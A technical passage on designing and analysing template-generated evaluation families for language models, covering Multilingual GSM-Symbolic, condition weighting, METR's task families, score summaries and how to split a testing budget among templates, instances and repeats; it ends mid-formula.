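A template needs a range for each slot, constraints that exclude bad combinations, and a formula for the answer. In an example from the documentation for *multilingual-gsm-symbolic*, a PyPI package that generates such questions, a fog bank crosses a city 42 miles wide at 3 miles an hour, and the model has to work out that this takes 14 hours. In the template, the speed can be any whole number from 1 to 19 and the width any whole number from 2 to 99. The constraint is that the speed must divide the width evenly, and the formula for the answer is the width divided by the speed.

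The constraint also changes the mix of speeds in the family. There are 19 × 98 = 1,862 pairs of speed and width, and only 343 satisfy it. Kirk and colleagues restrict a family to a subset by dividing each remaining weight by Z, the total weight of the contexts that remain. If every pair starts with a weight of 1/1,862, then Z is 343/1,862 and each valid pair ends up with a weight of 1/343. The valid pairs are still weighted equally, but a speed of 1 now accounts for 98 of the 343 pairs, or 29%, compared with about 5% before the constraint. At that speed the answer is just the width of the city, so more than a quarter of the family hardly tests division. Starting the speeds at 2 would fix this.

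A constraint can also exclude nothing. In another example on PyPI, a car travels at 20 to 90 miles an hour, in steps of 10, for 1 to 8 hours. The template requires the distance to be divisible by 10, which it always is. A few lines of code that count how many combinations each constraint removes would catch both cases.

The package also lets an evaluator vary only the names while keeping the numbers fixed. Varying one parameter at a time is useful for any family with several parameters, because if they all change at once, the evaluator can't tell which one caused a drop in score.

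### Building and checking Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

Multilingual GSM-Symbolic is based on GSM8K, a fixed set of more than 8,000 grade-school mathematics questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the GSM8K test questions into English templates by identifying the variables, their ranges and the conditions that keep the answers sensible. Enevoldsen and colleagues then made a version of each template in 15 languages, from Icelandic to Japanese, and generated 20 instances of each of the resulting 1,500 templates, for a total of 30,000 questions. They also released the code, so other evaluators can generate new, unpublished instances. The parallel benchmark *MGSM-Pro* (2026) has five versions of each question in nine languages, but according to Enevoldsen and colleagues, its makers did not release the templates or the code.

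Native speakers with higher education did the translation. All of them chose to correct a draft from a language model, typically GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8. The team did not evaluate any of the models that wrote the drafts, so no model had the advantage of being tested on its own phrasing.

The translators also adapted currencies, units, numerals and cultural references. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore call two versions equivalent if they need the same reasoning and the same operations, even if the text differs. Metric units could still be easier or harder, so the team made a metric version of the English templates and ran an equivalence test, a statistical test of whether two averages differ by less than a chosen margin. The averages were equivalent to within one percentage point, so the change of units does not explain the gaps between English and other languages.

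The checks ran on the English templates first, to stop errors from spreading to the translations. Translators worked from existing versions and used the Danish text for seven languages, including German, Russian and Icelandic, so a mistake in the Danish would have reached all seven.

An automated test suite checked for mechanical errors. It filled each template with the values from the original question, then checked that the result matched the original text and that the values satisfied the template's constraints. The team added tests whenever a new kind of error turned up. These tests can detect a missing slot or a wrong default number, but they can't check whether a Marathi sentence sounds natural or means the same as the English one. The project relied on native speakers for that, with a single speaker in 11 of the 15 languages.

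To look for faults, the team also had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer 20 instances of each question. People reviewed every template on which it made a mistake, reading its reasoning to see where it had gone wrong. One of these questions asked how much more likely a player is to roll a number greater than 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the first chance is also 200% of the second, and Enevoldsen and colleagues accepted both readings as valid. (A strict reader might answer 100%, because 50 is 100% more than 25.) To remove the ambiguity, they added "expressed as percentage points" to the question.

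The original GSM8K question had the same ambiguity. A template makes such a flaw easier to find, because when a model's answers differ from the answer key on several instances of the same template, the template is the likely source.

This check finds only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, so it misses an ambiguous question if the model happens to choose the same reading as the key. Mirzadeh and colleagues used two other checks that can catch some of these questions. They read ten random instances of every template by hand, whether or not any model had failed on them, and after testing all their models they went back to any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

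### Templates and model-written generators

An evaluator can also ask a language model to write the instances from a description. Anthropic's tool Bloom, for example, generates scenarios for testing how models behave. Such a generator can produce conversations, documents and social situations that no list of slots would contain. But it has no formula to supply the *label*, the recorded correct answer, as a template does. If the same model writes both the scenario and the label, one misunderstanding can corrupt both, and a tested model that shares the misunderstanding would be marked correct.

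The label therefore has to come from a source other than the generator, such as a set of tests that the code must pass for a programming task, or the policy itself for a question about company policy. Experts can label a sample when no such source exists. The evaluator can also combine the two methods by fixing the facts that determine the correct behaviour, such as who owns the account, and having the generator write the rest of the text. The label then follows from the fixed facts, and a reviewer only has to confirm that the finished text states them and does not contradict them.

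Kirk and colleagues similarly recommend that reinforcement learning environments combine seeded generation with factors a researcher can control. An environment generated entirely from seeds, like Procgen, has plenty of variety, but they argue that it limits the precision of research. The levels generated from seeds 41 and 42 differ in ways nobody chose, so a researcher who sees an agent pass one and fail the other learns little about why.

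People can also generate the instances. For *Macaron*, a multilingual reasoning benchmark, native speakers filled 100 templates with material from 20 cultural contexts, producing 11,862 instances in 20 languages. This gives more natural variety than a program filling slots and keeps the structure of a template, but someone has to spend time on each new instance.

There is some evidence that unreviewed model-written text changes a test. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared the machine-translated Icelandic templates with versions that native speakers had corrected, using the same one-point margin as for metric units. The average scores were not equivalent, and the p-value (above 0.999) suggests that they differed by clearly more than one point. The comparison covers only one language, which has few speakers, and translating a finished question is easier than writing a new scenario with the right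 label, so we can infer little from it about how often a generator gets labels wrong. It does support having people check the text even when a formula supplies the answers.

### Signs of a bad family

Some instances may be impossible. In the pencil template, Maya always buys at least 10 pencils and gives away at most 10, so she never gives away more than she has. If an evaluator wants more variety and lets her give away up to 20, 37 of the 1,440 combinations of numbers leave her with fewer than zero pencils. These are only 2.6% of the combinations, so someone who reads ten random instances has a 77% chance of seeing none of them. Requiring that the answer not be negative removes them all. Tests of agents can also include impossible tasks, for example when one condition removes the only tool that could finish the task. The evaluator can check for this by running a scripted solution, or asking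 a person to do the task, under every setting of the tools.

Generated instances may also be harder than the originals. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.14 percentage points lower on the generated questions than on the original GSM8K. *MGSM-Pro* also reports large drops in many languages with little training text when the digits change. Models may do better on the originals because they memorised them, but a generator can also make questions harder by accident, and larger numbers are one possible cause of the drop in GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping their number ranges close to the original values and checking that models could still do the arithmetic. An evaluator can compare digit counts, step counts and text length in the two sets before running any model.

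Translation can change a problem's difficulty even when the arithmetic stays the same. Enevoldsen and colleagues allowed each template's difficulty to vary by language, and these template-specific effects had a spread more than three times that of the overall differences between languages. Some of this variation may be genuine, because a sentence that is simple in one language can be awkward in another, and some may come from poor translations. The templates with the largest effects are the ones to send back to a native speaker first.

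The hardest fault to detect is a parameter that unintentionally changes the correct answer, because the instance looks normal and the software still marks it. The most direct check is to have people answer a sample of instances without seeing the answer key. If a parameter should not affect the answer, such as tone, they should see the versions separately so that their first answer does not influence their second. If their answers disagree with the key or differ between versions, the evaluator has to correct the label, reclassify the parameter, or reject the instance.

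Evaluators need to record rejections separately, because rejections can change the mix of instances in the family. If reviewers discard 2% of the English instances and 20% of the Marathi ones, the family will contain less Marathi than the evaluator intended, and probably less of the difficult Marathi, unless the evaluator replaces the lost instances or reweights the remaining ones.

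## Weighting the conditions and summarising the results

A family of conditions has no single ranking until somebody decides how much each condition counts. In the invented example, model A leads model B by 10 points under condition 1 and trails by 15, 20 and 25 points under the other three. Let w be the weight on condition 1, and let the other three conditions share the rest equally. A's lead in the family score is then

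10w − 20(1 − w) = 30w − 20,

because A trails by 20 points on average under those three conditions. The lead is zero when w is two thirds. A ranks first above that point and B ranks first below it. With w at 0.8, for example, A leads by 4 points.

The tie point moves if the other conditions share the remaining weight unequally. If it all goes to condition 2, where A trails by the least, A needs just over 60% of the weight on condition 1 to rank first. If it all goes to condition 4, A needs just over 71%. People who agree that condition 1 deserves less than 60% will therefore all rank B first, however they weight the other conditions. If one model wins under every condition, it ranks first under any choice of weights.

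### Where the weights come from

Weighting conditions by how often they occur suits an evaluator who wants to know a system's average performance in use. Jayawardana and colleagues could count junctions in Salt Lake City, but few evaluators of language models have such good records of use. Past frequency is also a poor guide when people choose the conditions deliberately. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime will use whatever phrasing works, however rare it is in ordinary conversation.

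Weights can also reflect importance. Jayawardana and colleagues allow for this in their formula, and give the example of a city where an urban junction matters more than a suburban one. For a safety test, the evaluator can multiply each condition's frequency by the harm that a failure would cause, then rescale the products to add up to 1. If 1% of requests are dangerous and a failure on one of them is 100 times as harmful as a failure on a routine request, the dangerous requests get just over half the weight. If a failure on one is 1,000 times as harmful, they get 91%. Severity weights stop common, harmless conditions from swamping rare, dangerous ones, but they depend heavily on estimates of harm that reasonable people will dispute.

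Even with equal weights, the results depend on how the evaluator divides up the family. If the evaluator writes seven near-copies of condition 1 and one version of each other condition, the copies make up 70% of the test and A moves into first place. This can happen by accident, because some kinds of task are much easier to produce in bulk than others.

### METR's task families

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, weights its tasks to limit this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, and groups similar ones into *task families*. One family consists of making crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make a 3×3 crossword is more likely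 to manage a 5×5 one, so the second task provides less new information than an unrelated task would.

Kwa and colleagues weight each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n before rescaling, so the family's total weight is √n. The table compares this with two alternatives.

| Tasks in the family | Total weight if every task counts equally | Total weight at 1/√n per task | Total weight at 1/n per task |
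|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The 1/√n weight is a compromise. Equal weights would make sense if the results within a family were unrelated, and 1/n would make sense if they were identical. In the invented example, putting A in front would take seven copies of condition 1 with equal weights and 37 with 1/√n, and no number of copies would be enough with 1/n.

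The rule greatly reduces the weight of METR's shortest tasks. The suite includes 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, in only five families. Together they count for at most about 18 stand-alone tasks, regardless of how they are divided among the families.

When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights and with 1/n, their results were largely the same. This is good evidence for their main finding, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes over that period, and a modest change of weights could hardly hide such growth. It is weaker evidence about the order of two similar models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 58% of attempts on one part of the suite, a varied set of software tasks called HCAST, and an earlier model, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 46%. On RE-Bench, seven research-engineering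 tasks that each take an expert about eight hours, the earlier model led by 11% to 4%. An average of the two parts would put the earlier model first if RE-Bench had more than about 63% of the weight. (With about eight attempts per task, the RE-Bench gap amounts to roughly four successful runs, so it may be due to chance.)

Weighting by family reduces the effect of repetition, but it can't make the tasks representative of real work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's method, treats the tasks as a sample from some relevant distribution. METR has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but a time horizon still describes only the kind of work the tasks come from.

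### Choosing a summary

After fixing the weights, the evaluator still has to decide how to summarise the scores. The table shows several summaries for models A and B, with all conditions weighted equally.

| Summary | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How well does the model do on average? | 60 | 72.5 |
| Low quantile: the highest score reached under at least 75% of conditions | What level can users expect under most conditions? | 50 | 70 |
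| Worst condition | How badly does the model do where it is weakest? | 40 | 65 |
| Share of conditions at 70 or above | How often is the model good enough, if 70 is enough? | 25% | 75% |
| Share of conditions at 85 or above | How often is it good enough, if 85 is needed? | 25% | 0% |

B leads on the first four summaries and A leads on the last. An evaluator who reports the share of conditions above a threshold therefore needs a reason for the threshold that doesn't come from the results. For example, the threshold could be the accuracy below which a hospital would have to recheck every answer.

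The mean lets a high score under one condition make up for a low score under another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows that in video games, a very high score on one game can dominate the mean. The median is too insensitive, because a method could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The paper recommends the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This works well for comparing learning methods from a few training runs, but it is a bad choice for a safety test because the bottom quarter contains the failures that the evaluator most needs to know about.

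Reporting the score on the worst condition requires no weights, since any condition in the family can set the result. But the choice of which conditions to include matters more, because adding one strange condition can change the result completely. The lowest observed score also tends to fall as the evaluator tests more conditions, so a comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same conditions.

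### Performance profiles and dominance

A *performance profile* shows all the scores at once. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of conditions under which the model scores at least τ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on the field, gives the formula for equally weighted scores. With weights it becomes

P(τ) = Σ p(c) × 1[s(m,c) ≥ τ],

where the last factor is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not.

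A graph can plot the share of conditions on which a model scores at least a given threshold, with thresholds from 0 to 100 on the horizontal axis. Model A's curve stays at 100% up to a threshold of 40, its lowest score, then drops to 75%. It drops to 50% after 50, to 25% after 60 and to zero after 90. Model B's curve stays at 100% up to 65, then drops by 25 percentage points after each of 65, 70, 75 and 80. B's curve is higher between 40 and 75, the two coincide between 75 and 80, and A's is higher between 80 and 90.

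You can read every summary in the table from these curves. The worst score is where a curve first falls below 100%, and the low quantile is where it first falls below 75%. The mean is the area under the curve, which for A is 40 + 7.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 60.

If one model's curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, and higher at some, the first model *stochastically dominates* the second. It then has at least as good a result on every summary in the table, whatever threshold or quantile the evaluator picks. Neither A nor B dominates, because their curves cross. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is usual on benchmarks with many tasks. (For a score such as traffic delay, where lower is better, the evaluator counts the conditions at or below each threshold.)

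A model can dominate another without scoring higher under every condition, and the dominance can disappear when the weights change. Suppose that model C scores 90 and 50 under two conditions and model D scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, C dominates because its better score is higher than D's better score and its worse score is higher than D's worse score. But D is 30 points ahead under the second condition. If that condition has 90% of the weight, D's mean is 76 and C's is 54.

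The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one score. Agarwal and colleagues build their profiles from every run on every task, so the curves mix differences between tasks with random variation between runs. A language model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would have the same profile as a model that always answers half the questions correctly and always fails the other half. s(m,c) averages repeated attempts under each condition first, which distinguishes these two models.

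### Benchmarks as elections

Weights matter more when different models do better under different conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) studies this by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. *Cardinal* benchmarks average the scores, as the family score does. *Ordinal* benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task, and usually rank models by how often they beat one another.

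Using only the order stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating, but it creates another problem. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, applies to ordinal benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. If the rule has to handle every possible set of task rankings, it cannot meet all of these requirements:

- No single task decides every comparison by itself.
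- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Ranking by wins breaks the last requirement. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tasks rank three models X, Y, Z, three tasks rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X and Y tie with 10 wins each. Then a fourth model enters, which loses to Y on all nine tasks but beats X on three. Y now has 19 wins and X has 16, although no task has changed its mind about X and Y. (The paper gives X 17 wins, but its rankings yield 16.)

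Cardinal benchmarks avoid this problem because adding a model cannot change the other models' averages. To test how stable these benchmarks are, Zhang and Hardt imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers is kept, a score s becomes αs + (1 − α)q, where q is the score against random answers. Since q is the same for every model, the change affects the ranking exactly as multiplying the task's weight by α would. They then used an algorithm to search for the values of α that changed the overall ranking most.

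They compared this sensitivity with *diversity*, a measure that is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. The table shows three of the seven cardinal benchmarks, all of them tests of language models. The largest move is the biggest change in any model's position, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap | Largest move |
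|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by swapped pairs, and 0.77 when they used the largest move. They also tested eleven ordinal benchmarks by adding weaker models to a ranking of the top fifth, and found lower correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. Their plots include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which would strengthen the correlations if the calculation included them.

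The percentages in the table are worst cases. The algorithm searched for weights that would disrupt the ranking, and it could make the large change of cutting a task's weight to 1% of its original value or less. The results of a milder test are more worrying. When the algorithm had to keep at least half of each task's answers, so that no weight fell by more than half, 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM still swapped order, and one model moved about 45 places out of 100.

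These changes preserve the order of the models on each task, which is why Zhang and Hardt call them irrelevant, but they also shrink the gaps between the models, and an average is supposed to take account of gaps. The result is better read as a measure of how much a ranking depends on its weights. An evaluator could make a ranking more stable by dropping the conditions under which the models rank differently, but that would hide the difference from users who face those conditions.

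### Fixing the weights before seeing the results

An evaluator who already knows the scores of A and B can make either model win by choosing w, and can probably find a respectable argument for it. The evaluator should therefore publish the weights, the main summary and any thresholds before running the models. METR's weights fall somewhat short of this standard, because Kwa and colleagues used their robustness checks to inform their choice of method, but they published the alternatives, so readers can judge how much the choice matters.

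The evaluator should also publish the ranking under several defensible weightings, such as equal weights, estimated frequency, and frequency multiplied by harm. For two models, a range of weights is often enough. If everyone agrees that condition 1 deserves between 20% and 50% of the weight, with the rest shared equally, B leads by between 5 and 14 points whichever weight in that range is used. If the range includes two thirds, where the models tie, the evaluator should report that tie point and state that the order depends on the weights. Publishing the score under each condition also lets users with different priorities calculate their own rankings.

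## Dividing a limited budget among templates, instances and repeats

A short template can yield thousands of instances, and a family can have hundreds of templates, so evaluators usually test a sample. Suppose the budget is 2,000 calls, where a call is one attempt by the model at one instance. The evaluator can use them to test more templates, more instances of each template, or the same instances repeatedly. The precision of the score depends on how the calls are divided among these options.

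### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the evaluator draws T templates independently from a population of templates, generates n random instances of each, and lets the model try each instance once. Let q be the model's chance of success on a random instance of a given template. The observed average for a template differs from the model's overall score for two reasons. First, some templates are harder than others, which is measured by the template variance V, the variance of q between templates. Second, the model may do better or worse than q on the particular instances drawn. A single right-or-wrong mark has variance q(1 − q), so the average of n marks has variance q(1 − q)/n. Let W be the mean of q(1 − q) over the templates.

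The two variances add up, so one template's average has variance V + W/n. Averaging over T independent templates divides this by T:

variance of the mean score = (V + W/n) / T.

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and an approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Adding templates shrinks both terms of the variance, while adding instances per template shrinks only the second.

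The table shows five ways to divide 2,000 calls, using invented values of V = 0.05 and W = 0.10. For right-or-wrong marks, V + W equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean score, so these values fit a model that gets about 82% right.

| Templates | Instances of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.35 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.87 |

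With 100 templates, even an unlimited number of instances would only bring the standard error down to 2.24 points.

An evaluator who treats the 2,000 answers as independent will report a standard error of 0.87 points regardless of the number of templates. With 100 templates, the correct standard error is 2.7 times as large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same mistake in tests that run each coding problem five times. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half the correct width for a claim about new problems. They were about twice the correct width for a claim about the fixed set, because pooling counted differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

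Similarly, if the claim concerns only the 100 templates on the list, the template variance drops out of the formula. Using 20 instances of each template then gives a standard error of 0.71 points.

Weighting templates unequally makes a score less precise. If the weights p sum to 1, T in the formula becomes 1/Σp². For example, if 10 of 100 templates share half the weight equally and the other 90 share the rest equally, the score is only as precise as one from 36 equally weighted templates. The formula also assumes that templates are independent, so ten rewrites of one idea count as fewer than ten templates.

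### The cost of writing templates

The table favours 2,000 templates with one instance each, but somebody has to write and check every template. Let a be the cost of a template and b the cost of one call. (If the evaluator tests several models, b is the cost of one call to each of them.) A budget B then buys T = B/(a + nb) templates, and the variance becomes

(V + W/n)(a + nb) / B.

This is smallest when n = √(Wa/(Vb)). Zhou and colleagues give the same formula for the number of runs per coding problem. If templates are free, the formula gives zero, and the evaluator should use the minimum of one instance per template. The best n rises only with the square root of the cost of a template.

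Suppose a template costs as much as 200 calls. With the invented variances, the best n is √(2 × 200) = 20, and a budget worth 22,000 calls buys 100 templates with 20 instances each. Halving n to 10 buys four more templates, and doubling it to 40 buys nine fewer. Either change raises the standard error only from 2.35 to 2.40 points, so a rough estimate of the costs is good enough. Using one instance per template would be a mistake, because the savings buy only nine more templates and the standard error rises to 3.71 points.

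The cost of preparing a test relative to running it differs greatly between kinds of test. Generating a short arithmetic answer costs very little compared with paying a native speaker to check a translated template. An agent that works on a task for hours may cost more to run than the task cost to write, so one or two instances of each task may be best.

### Repeated attempts at the same instance

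A model may answer the same instance correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let p now be its chance of success on a particular instance. W then splits into the variance of p between instances of the same template, which we can call I, and the mean of p(1 − p), which is the noise N between attempts. With r attempts at each instance, the variance of the score is

(V + I/n + N/(nr)) / T.

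Repeats shrink only the last term, while new instances shrink the last two. If W = 0.10 consists of I = 0.06 and N = 0.04, then 20 calls on each of 100 templates give a standard error of 2.35 points with 20 instances tried once, 2.41 with 10 instances tried twice, and 3.35 with one instance tried 20 times. When a program can generate new instances at no extra cost, using a call to repeat an old instance never makes the family score more precise than using it on a new one.

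Repeats make more sense when each new instance takes up more of the budget. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, using two prompts and five runs of each. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed or failed all five times, which left little noise for repetition to average out. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They estimate that a repeat is worthwhile once a new, checked problem takes up more of the budget than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem would be ideal if a problem took up as much as about 88 runs. They used a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and a higher one would probably make repeats more valuable.

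If an evaluator cares only about a fixed list of questions, then once every question has been used, the remaining budget can only go to repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' work, gives the relevant formula. If the evaluator draws M of the N₀ questions without replacement, the variance due to the choice of questions is (1 − M/N₀)S²/M, where S² is the variance between questions. The paper adds the noise between calls to this term. Once M reaches N₀, the question term is zero and only the call noise remains.

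Repeats are also necessary when the result for one condition matters by itself. If a model gives dangerous instructions on one attempt in ten, testing it once will usually miss the problem.

Adding instances or repeats does not reduce errors that affect every instance. For example, a judge model that is biased towards one system's style will show that bias however many items it scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) argues that in benchmarks that use judges, only adding judges, not items, reduces this variance.

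Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much an evaluation gains from spreading its budget of calls more widely. In one test, on 141 items based on the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the mean score, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projected that replacing one judge and one prompt with three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut the standard error by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

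On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions scored with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions were instead the largest source of variation. Messing compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan based on a pilot. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, but after that, extra calls didn't help. The pilot-based plan then used new wordings of the prompt, and at the larger budgets its error was about half that of asking once.

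### What resampling 100 templates showed

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested how many of their 100 mathematics templates, and how many of the 20 instances of each, an evaluator needs. They also ran the original question behind each template for comparison. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of templates at random and compared how the models ranked on each set with how they ranked on all 100. They also calculated the standard error of one model's score in one language.

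| Templates | Generated instances: rank correlation | Generated instances: standard error | Original questions: rank correlation | Original questions: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.964 | 7.26 | 0.914 | 10.60 |
| 20 | 0.977 | 5.13 | 0.951 | 7.49 |
| 50 | 0.991 | 3.24 | 0.983 | 4.74 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 2.29 | 1.000 | 3.35 |

The ranking from ten templates with generated instances correlated with the full ranking at a rho of 0.96, and 50 templates gave 0.99. Estimating the scores precisely required many more templates. With all 100, the standard error was still 2.29 points, and halving it would take about 400.

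Generated instances reduced the standard error by a factor of 1.46 at every number of templates. The formula predicts that averaging 20 instances instead of marking one question would produce most of this gain. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that about 213 original questions would match the precision of the 100 templates. The templates take 2,000 calls instead of 213, so they save human work but require more computing.

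Most of the benefit came from the first few instances. Going from 5 to 10 instances per template cut the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 cut it by 3%. Adding instances beyond 20 could cut it by at most another 3.4%, because template variance already made up 93% of the total. These figures imply a V of about 0.049 and a W of about 0.073, close to the invented values above.

The instances were similar because the generator changed only names, numbers and surface details. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that changing the problems' structure as well would move some of the variance from templates to instances, which would make extra instances more useful.

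Despite the high rank correlations, ten templates may not be enough to separate models of similar ability. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose their models to show the effect of size, and a model one standard deviation above the average size is about 13 times as large as one that is one standard deviation below it. Large differences in ability are easy to detect. The correlations are also high partly because the smaller samples come from the same 100 templates that define the full order, which makes some agreement automatic. In addition, all models answer the same templates, so a hard draw lowers every score together.

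Suppose that with ten templates the standard error of the *difference* between two models is 4 points. If one model is truly 20 points better, the two will almost never swap ranks. If it is 2 points better, they will swap in about 31% of samples. With 100 templates the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.3 points, and the close pair still swaps in about 6% of samples. Such swaps barely change a correlation over 48 widely spread model configurations, but they are the main concern for a developer choosing between the best two models.

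An evaluator with only a few templates in a new language can also use results from other languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy in a language they had left out, using the model's results in other languages and the features of the left-out language. With no templates in that language, the average error was 5.98 points. Adding one template raised it to 8.38 points, because a single template may be unusually easy or hard, while adding ten lowered it to 4.19 points.

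### Random and clustered samples of a family

Evaluators can also choose conditions without drawing them at random. Jayawardana and colleagues compared three methods of estimating a traffic controller's average score over the 164 Salt Lake City junctions without testing it at every one.

Sampling *with replacement* draws each junction with probability equal to its weight, and may draw the same one several times. The estimate is the unweighted average of the scores. It is unbiased, but Jayawardana and colleagues found that it varied greatly from sample to sample.

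Jayawardana and colleagues sampled junctions *without replacement*, so none was drawn twice, and then weighted each sampled junction by how common it is, rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This worked well when the weights were unrelated to the controllers' failures. The method often made controllers look too good when junctions with long delays had low weights, and it made them look too bad when those junctions had high weights. This is probably because the method counts frequency twice. A junction that is twice as common as another is about twice as likely to enter a small sample and then gets twice the weight, so it has about four times the influence. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing junctions with equal probability and weighting them afterwards.

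Jayawardana and colleagues' third method uses *k-means clustering*, which sorts items into k groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They grouped the junctions by features such as lane length and traffic inflow. For each group, they tested the real junction nearest to the centre and gave it the group's total weight.

Clustering generally gave the best and least variable estimates in traffic control and in the families of cartpole, pendulum and half-cheetah tasks. But to be reasonably accurate, it needed a budget of about half the family, or 82 of the 164 junctions.

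So many junctions are necessary partly because of occasional large failures. The hypothetical controller from earlier, which scores 0.8 at 80% of junctions and 5 at the rest, has a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 1.68. With equal weights, 82 draws with replacement give a standard error of 0.19. Drawing 82 of the 164 junctions without replacement reduces it to 0.13, because the evaluator has seen half of the family. Either error could hide a modest difference between two learned controllers.

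Clustering can also bias the estimate, whereas random sampling does not. Suppose a group contains ten junctions, and the controller fails at the two furthest from the group's centre. The group's true average is 1.64, but the junction nearest the centre, which is used to represent all ten, scores 0.8. Repeating the selection gives the same wrong estimate. To avoid this, an evaluator can draw two or more members of each group at random, which is a form of *stratified sampling*. The estimate is then right on average, and the differences within each group indicate how precise it is.

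Distances between conditions also depend on the units. In the Salt Lake City data, the standard deviation of traffic inflow is 774 vehicles an hour, and that of the number of lanes is 1.37. Unless the evaluator rescales the features, inflow will largely determine the groups. Jayawardana and colleagues warn that k-means also works poorly with many features, and suggest sampling with replacement in that case. For language models, software can measure how similar two prompts are, but similarly worded prompts may produce different behaviour.

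### Small subsets that preserve a ranking

If an evaluator already has every model's result on every test, an algorithm can search for a small subset of tests that gives the same ranking. *Efficiently Ranking Software Variants with Minimal Benchmarks* (Matricon, Acher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called BISS. It removes groups of tests, uses linear regression to weight the rest, and checks whether the weighted subset ranks the systems in the same order.

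BISS was tested on 50 benchmarks of language models and other software. It reduced the amount of testing by an average of 44% when the ranking had to stay identical, and by 49% when a Kendall's tau of 0.99 was accepted instead of 1. On 17 benchmarks, including the programming test HumanEval with 164 tasks and 120 models, it found nothing to remove. On Defects4J, a benchmark of 484 software bugs, a different search method found that 5% of the bugs (about 24) were enough to rank all 22 language models correctly.

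A subset of tests that reproduces a known ranking may rank new models poorly. Matricon and colleagues tested this by choosing Defects4J subsets using only the nine models released before October 2024. A few bugs were enough to rank those nine, but the same bugs ranked the full set of models poorly. Subsets chosen with the 17 models available by January 2025 did better, though not perfectly. On the BNSL-2016 benchmark, one test was enough to rank the systems, but which test worked depended heavily on which systems were compared.

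Matricon and colleagues also found that adding tests sometimes made a ranking less stable, and that their method could then wrongly label a test as necessary. They consider the effect minor. In theory, a subset that gives the right ranking should still give it after an addition, because the new test could have a weight of zero. A plausible cause of the instability is that the regression is fitted to total scores, so new weights can bring the predictions closer overall and still swap two nearly tied systems. By contrast, adding randomly drawn templates makes a score more precise on average, although a particular addition can still swap a close pair.

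These subsets are useful for frequent checks during development, when the systems resemble those used to choose the tests. They are not suitable for estimating a model's accuracy or finding rare failures, because the search keeps a test only if it helps to rank the systems. It therefore discards tests that every known model passes, even though a new model might fail them.

### From a pilot to a stopping rule

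An evaluator can plan the main test with a small pilot. The pilot should use randomly drawn templates and at least two instances of each, because template variance can't be separated from instance variance with only one. Repeating some instances two or three times also gives an estimate of the noise between attempts. For fixed coding problems, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

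Suppose the pilot has 30 templates with 10 instances each, or 300 calls. For each template, let f be the share of instances that the model gets right. Then

estimate of W = mean of f(1 − f) × n/(n − 1)

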